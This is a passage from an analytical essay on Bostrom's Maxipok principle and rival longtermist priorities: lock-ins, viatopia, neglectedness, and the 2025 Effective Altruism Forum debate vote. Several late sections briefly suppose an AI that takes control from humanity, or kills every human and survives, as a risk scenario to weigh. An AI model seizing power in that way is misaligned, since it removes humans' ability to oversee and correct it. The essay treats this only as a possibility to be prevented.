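On this view, surviving futures can vary widely in value, but it holds that when people do lasting and predictable damage, the damage is usually large. Cotton-Barratt stresses that the claim covers only most cases, and accepts exceptions such as a universe split evenly between a civilisation that uses its half well and one that doesn't. He thinks the claim could still guide many decisions.

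Suppose we face ten equally likely harmful lock-ins. Eight would destroy 95 per cent of the future's value and two would destroy 20 per cent. The eight severe cases contribute 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.76 to the average loss, and the two milder cases contribute 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. Working on the milder cases would be better only if the same effort could prevent a share of them more than 19 times as large. If there were five of each, the threshold would be just under five times, which work on a neglected problem might well exceed.

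Cotton-Barratt offers this version as an intuition and does not argue for it. It also depends on how good the future would be without the lock-in. Suppose a regime would permanently hold civilisation at 0.05 of the best feasible value. If civilisation would otherwise reach 0.9, the regime removes more than nine-tenths of the value, which is a catastrophe. But if it would otherwise reach only 0.1, the figure MacAskill uses to illustrate his case for better futures, the regime halves the value. That loss would still be enormous, but it would not count under Maxipok. The weaker Dichotomy is therefore more plausible to someone who expects a civilisation that keeps its options open to do very well.

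It also does not cover improvements. A change that permanently raised the future's value from 0.1 to 0.2 would double it, and there could be many opportunities for such changes even if most harmful lock-ins are catastrophes.

### What rival countries could agree on

Another commenter on the forum summary defended Maxipok as something people can coordinate around. The commenter argued that the United States, China and Russia might agree not to do things that would end the world, but would find it much harder to agree on which values to lock in, or even on how to decide. The commenter worried that moving away from Maxipok would lead towards "pivotal acts", a term in AI safety for drastic steps that let one group settle the outcome for everyone, but still wanted American officials to think about what a good near-term position for humanity would look like.

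Moral uncertainty is a related reason for caution. Tremlett (2025), in *Discussion Thread*, the page for a debate week on the Effective Altruism Forum, wrote that visions of the future he would have found unobjectionable a century ago would probably seem bad to him today. He was therefore comfortable with making sure there is a future, which most moral views recommend, but not with doing more to shape it. One reader replied that this is self-defeating, because if every vision of the future turns out badly there is little reason to survive. I don't think that follows, since a future could be good because later people rejected our ideas about it.

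A participant in a symposium during the same week described trajectory changes as long-term power grabs by people with particular values, though they called this view cynical and oversimplified. They pointed out that powerful people compete fiercely for resources now but mostly care little about the distant future. Changes that would not shift power until much later might therefore meet less resistance.

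The coordination argument is convincing for extinction, but less so for the other catastrophes Maxipok covers. Governments that agree extinction would be terrible may disagree about whether a particular permanent world order would be a catastrophe, especially if one of them would run it. And some alternatives to Maxipok don't require agreement about values. Countries that disagree about who should own other planets could, for that reason, agree to leave them unclaimed for 50 years.

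### Whether the rule could justify terrible acts

In a LessWrong post, the philosopher Émile Torres, then writing as Phil Torres, argued that following Maxipok could itself lead to catastrophe through space settlement. Torres worried that settlers in distant star systems might develop into very different kinds of beings, live too far apart for any authority to keep the peace, and fight wars far worse than any on Earth.

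One reader objected that Maxipok is mostly about preventing extinction, not settling space. Torres answered that the purpose of avoiding an existential catastrophe is to reach technological maturity, a level of control over nature that would require settling space. Bostrom's definition of maturity is slightly different because it requires only capabilities, so humanity could reach maturity by becoming able to settle space, even if it never did so. Torres is still partly right, because Bostrom would probably regard a civilisation that never used those capabilities as having wasted most of its potential.

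However, if settling space would probably lead to permanent ruin, Maxipok would be a reason not to do it. Torres's argument is therefore strongest against people who assume that spreading out makes humanity safer.

A more serious problem for the rule is that it could justify great harms that fall short of existential catastrophe. On Bostrom's 2013 figures, reducing existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth a hundred million lives. A government that believed a war would reduce the risk by that much could calculate that the war was worth fighting even if it killed 50 million people. The rule could also be used to defend very intrusive policies. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom wrote that civilisation would need ubiquitous, real-time worldwide surveillance to have a general capacity to deal with certain extremely dangerous inventions. He did not recommend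 such surveillance all things considered, but someone who cared only about existential risk would find it hard to reject.

Bostrom would reply that Maxipok is not absolute, since there are other moral ends. People can also combine it with ordinary rules against lying and killing. One voter in Tremlett's thread, who expected the far future to be worse than nothing, was asked why they did not try to make extinction more likely. They answered that it would be hard to do without breaking such good rules.

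The alternatives need such limits just as much, because making a large enough future a tiny fraction better can also seem to justify a war. MacAskill (2025) warns in *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?* that some utopian movements of the twentieth century were extraordinarily harmful, which should make us wary of any plan based on a narrow idea of the ideal society. Someone who believes they know what the best society looks like may be more dangerous than someone who only wants to prevent extinction.

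### Grand challenges and lock-ins

MacAskill and Assadi first suggest that people concerned with the long run should work on *grand challenges*. These are events in which people's decisions could change the expected value of Earth-originating life by at least one part in a thousand. Their examples include the rights of digital minds, the governance of space and the institutions in place when AGI arrives.

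If humanity has an 80 per cent chance of survival, and the future has no value after a catastrophe, meeting the threshold requires changing that chance by 0.08 percentage points or making every future in which humanity survives 0.1 per cent better. Large existential risks easily meet the threshold, but smaller ones do not. Bostrom considers the chance of extinction from asteroids, supervolcanoes and other natural hazards extremely small over a century, so these are probably not grand challenges this century.

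The threshold measures how much is at stake, not how much a particular person can do. Suppose that one challenge could change the future's value by 5 per cent, but a donor can achieve only a hundred-thousandth of that. A second challenge could change it by only 0.2 per cent, but the same donor can achieve a thousandth of that. Donating to the second does four times as much good. The list is useful for finding neglected problems, but a donor who follows Maxipok at least knows which effect to look for.

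Their more specific advice is to delay lock-in or improve it. *Beyond Existential Risk* suggests several ways to buy time:

- international agreements that slow the development of AGI, for example by limiting computing power
- treaties that lapse unless governments renew them, especially treaties on digital rights and space resources
- a temporary ban on settling or claiming resources beyond Earth.

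To improve whatever does become permanent, they suggest spreading control of AGI among several countries and companies, and encouraging people to debate and explore moral questions beforehand, perhaps with AI's help. They also suggest making sure that humble, morally motivated people design the lasting institutions. People could also try to influence which groups hold power when the lasting decisions are made.

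Delay is risky if the world stays dangerous in the meantime. If each extra year brings a 0.2 per cent chance of catastrophe, waiting is worthwhile only if it makes surviving futures more than about 0.2 per cent better per year. A treaty that lapses lets people correct a mistake, but it also lets a future dictator abandon a good agreement.

MacAskill and Assadi see their proposal as another step in a sequence. Fear of nuclear winter led scientists and philosophers to think about extinction in general, and Bostrom widened the concern to all existential risks. MacAskill and Assadi would replace "minimize existential risk" with "avoid negative lock-in events, and improve any lock-ins that do occur". People could follow this rule, which partly answers Cotton-Barratt's complaint. To apply it, though, they need to know which lock-ins are coming and which versions would be better, whereas Maxipok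 requires that knowledge only for the worst outcomes.

### Viatopia

Instead of aiming at an ideal society, MacAskill proposes aiming for *viatopia*, a state in which society is on course for a near-best future, though people don't yet know what that future looks like. The name roughly means "by way of this place". Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026) compares this to a teenager who doesn't know what career they want but knows that a good education will keep their options open.

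MacAskill contrasts viatopia with utopianism, which begins with a picture of the perfect society. People have been confident in such pictures since Plato, but later generations have usually found those visions appalling. He also contrasts viatopia with solving the most urgent problems one at a time, which the philosopher Karl Popper called piecemeal engineering. MacAskill sees a lot to like in this approach, but thinks superintelligence would bring many enormous problems at once. People would have to choose, for instance, between speeding AI up to cure diseases and slowing it down to become wiser and safer first. Solving urgent problems separately would not help them choose, and might lead them to take short-term gains at the expense of the long run.

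MacAskill borrows an idea from John Rawls to describe what viatopia might contain. Rawls called things like health, freedom of thought and wealth "primary goods", because rational people want them whatever else they want. MacAskill suggests that societies have primary goods too. His list, which he calls provisional, includes material abundance, scientific knowledge, the ability to avoid war and to gain from trade, and a very low risk of catastrophe. The list also includes conditions that would help a society choose well, such as open options, people who are willing to examine their values, debates that better arguments tend to win, and enough stability to protect all of this.

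Viatopia would give followers of Maxipok most of what they want, since existential risk would be very low. It also resembles Bostrom's idea of keeping humanity's options open and Cotton-Barratt's idea of good reflective governance. It could take the form of the long reflection, which MacAskill and Ord have both promoted.

The definition is hard to apply because it refers to a result nobody can observe in advance. Two societies could both be rich, peaceful and full of debate while only one is on course for a near-best future. The list of conditions gives people something to work towards, but its items can conflict. For example, a society that keeps every option open may be easy to overthrow, but making its deliberative institutions very stable closes some options.

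A reader of Forethought's newsletter suggested that society should perhaps never settle on a final answer about how to live, even after aeons, and should instead keep itself on course to become better. This would guard against overconfidence, but if people never act on an answer because a better one may turn up, they could lose much of the value that reflection was meant to secure. Another reader doubted there would be enough public will to slow down and think before AI companies and governments made irreversible changes.

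### Tractability, neglectedness and checking progress

All these alternatives are useful only if people can make a difference by following them. MacAskill admits that it is much less clear that such work is tractable than that it is important, and writes of his argument for it that "if the argument falls down, it falls down here". His main reason for hope is that work on AI safety and engineered pandemics looked just as intractable a decade earlier, and he was once very sceptical about it himself. Years of research and new organisations then made progress possible in both fields.

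This is a good reason to investigate, but weak evidence about what the investigation will find. We remember AI safety because it became a field, and some other causes that looked hopeless presumably stayed that way. AI safety researchers can also experiment on existing systems, which isn't possible for questions like how to govern a galaxy. Work on the character of AI systems or on preventing AI-assisted coups is closer to AI safety in this respect than space governance is.

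In the discussion of MacAskill's post, one commenter argued that promoting flourishing is more robust than promoting survival, because survival could turn out to be bad. Ben West replied that this becomes much more complicated in practice. For example, giving digital minds legal rights might protect them from terrible treatment, but they could soon outnumber humans and take over politically. He thought preventing extinction often seems to be one of the most robust things anyone can do. MacAskill agreed with the first commenter's main point but accepted that particular ways of promoting flourishing might not be robust at all. The aim is robust because a better future is good by definition, which gives little reassurance about any particular project.

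MacAskill's case is stronger on neglectedness. The more money and talent a problem already receives, the less an extra person usually adds. He argues that most people badly want to avoid dying or losing power in their own lifetimes, so clear warnings could lead governments to spend heavily on preventing a catastrophe. But few people care whether society makes a subtle moral mistake in several thousand years.

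He illustrates the first claim with the value of a statistical life, which US agencies use to decide how much to spend on safety. At about $10 million per life, reducing everyone's risk of death by 0.1 percentage points is worth $10,000 per person. For 340 million Americans that is $3.4 trillion, consistent with his figure of over $1 trillion. He doesn't expect anyone to spend this much.

Participants in the forum symposium doubted that the figure is very relevant to extinction. Agencies designed it for small trade-offs, and governments spend far more per life on air safety than on preventing disease. Rohin Shah, replying to MacAskill's post, also rejected the idea that high existential risk would require a surprising failure of rationality. Ageing has killed nearly everyone who did not die of something else first, yet people spend more time and money on their local sports team than on research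 to stop ageing. If this neglect is typical, preventing extinction could stay neglected too.

Whether work on better futures is neglected depends on what counts as such work. One voter in the 2025 debate pointed out that environmentalists, libertarians and practically every other political movement want to steer humanity in a better direction. Derek Shiller answered that these movements mostly assume the world will keep working as it has for the past 50 years, and that few people are thinking about how to live with widespread AGI. Both can be right, since democracy and education already receive vast resources, while hardly anyone works on who should own other star systems.

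In a comment from early 2026, MacAskill estimated that people in effective altruism and AI safety devote 10 to 100 times as much money and skilled labour to AI safety as to preventing small groups from using AI to seize extreme power. He also estimated a less than 1 per cent chance that some event by 2100 will stop Earth-originating life from ever spreading to the stars, and a more than 50 per cent chance of an event that meaningfully changes the long-term value of civilisation. He expected the second figure to be lower if the event's effect also had to be predictable, but still higher than the first.

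We can't use these two figures to compare Maxipok with its rivals. MacAskill assumes that an AI that took control from humanity would still settle space, so he counts a takeover among the events that change civilisation's value. Bostrom would call a takeover that left almost nothing of value an existential catastrophe, so preventing it is already a priority under Maxipok. To compare the rules, we need the chance of lasting changes that are large but not catastrophic, which MacAskill doesn't give in his comment.

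The same overlap appears in a survey MacAskill ran at a summit on existential security that February. He asked where a highly capable person should work. The 16 people who answered ranked AI-enabled concentration of human power first and misaligned AI second. AI's effects on reasoning and coordination tied for third with governance after AGI. Engineered pandemics came fifth, and space governance came last. MacAskill warned that the sample was tiny and probably unrepresentative. A follower of Maxipok could have given the same ranking, since a permanent dictatorship might be an existential catastrophe.

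Progress is hard to check under any of these rules. Bostrom wrote that most existential risk in the coming century may lie in speculative scenarios whose probability nobody can calculate rigorously, so a person who follows Maxipok can't measure whether an OK outcome has become more likely. But they can often measure something connected to it. For example, an accidental release of a dangerous virus is less likely if fewer laboratories keep it. People can also count the countries that protect free debate, but the connection between free debate today and good values in a million years is far less certain. For a donor choosing between two specific projects, having more reliable measures is probably Maxipok's biggest practical advantage, though mainly for work on extinction.

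### The 2025 vote

During the Effective Altruism Forum's Existential Choices Debate Week in March 2025, Tremlett asked readers how far they agreed that, on the margin, it is better to reduce the chance of our extinction than to increase the value of futures in which we survive. "On the margin" meant where the next talented person or funder with no prior preference would do the most good. Any forum user could vote, and five invited guests, including MacAskill, discussed the question with readers. A forum user who later analysed the results counted 366 votes and found a slight preference for improving the futures in which we survive.

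Several voters who favoured preventing extinction gave tractability as the reason. One thought that improving good futures was probably more important but much less tractable. Another expected extinction to be one of the very few things whose effects would last through much of the future. Some voters on the other side doubted that the future would be good enough to make survival the priority, and one suspected that improving the future was not much less tractable than preventing extinction.

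Voters also disagreed about what the question meant. Tremlett had defined "our" extinction as that of all Earth-originating intelligent life, so an AI that killed every human and survived would not have caused it. One voter ignored this definition, thinking it completely changed the meaning of the statement. Cotton-Barratt accepted it, and therefore treated nearly all work on existential risk from AI as work to improve the futures in which "we" survive. Another user thought he had moved his vote to the wrong end of the scale. Early in the week, Tremlett considered changing the definition so that a takeover by an AI without consciousness or moral value would count as extinction, but Cotton-Barratt objected that people would then disagree about what counted as extinction whenever they disagreed about morality.

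The vote therefore doesn't measure how many people accept Maxipok. Two people who both thought AI takeover was the most important problem could have voted on opposite sides, and one voter said they would have leaned towards agreeing if the statement had been about existential risk instead of extinction. The voters were also volunteers from one online community, many of whom had read the same arguments. The result does show that even people unusually familiar with those arguments were divided over whether preventing extinction should come first.
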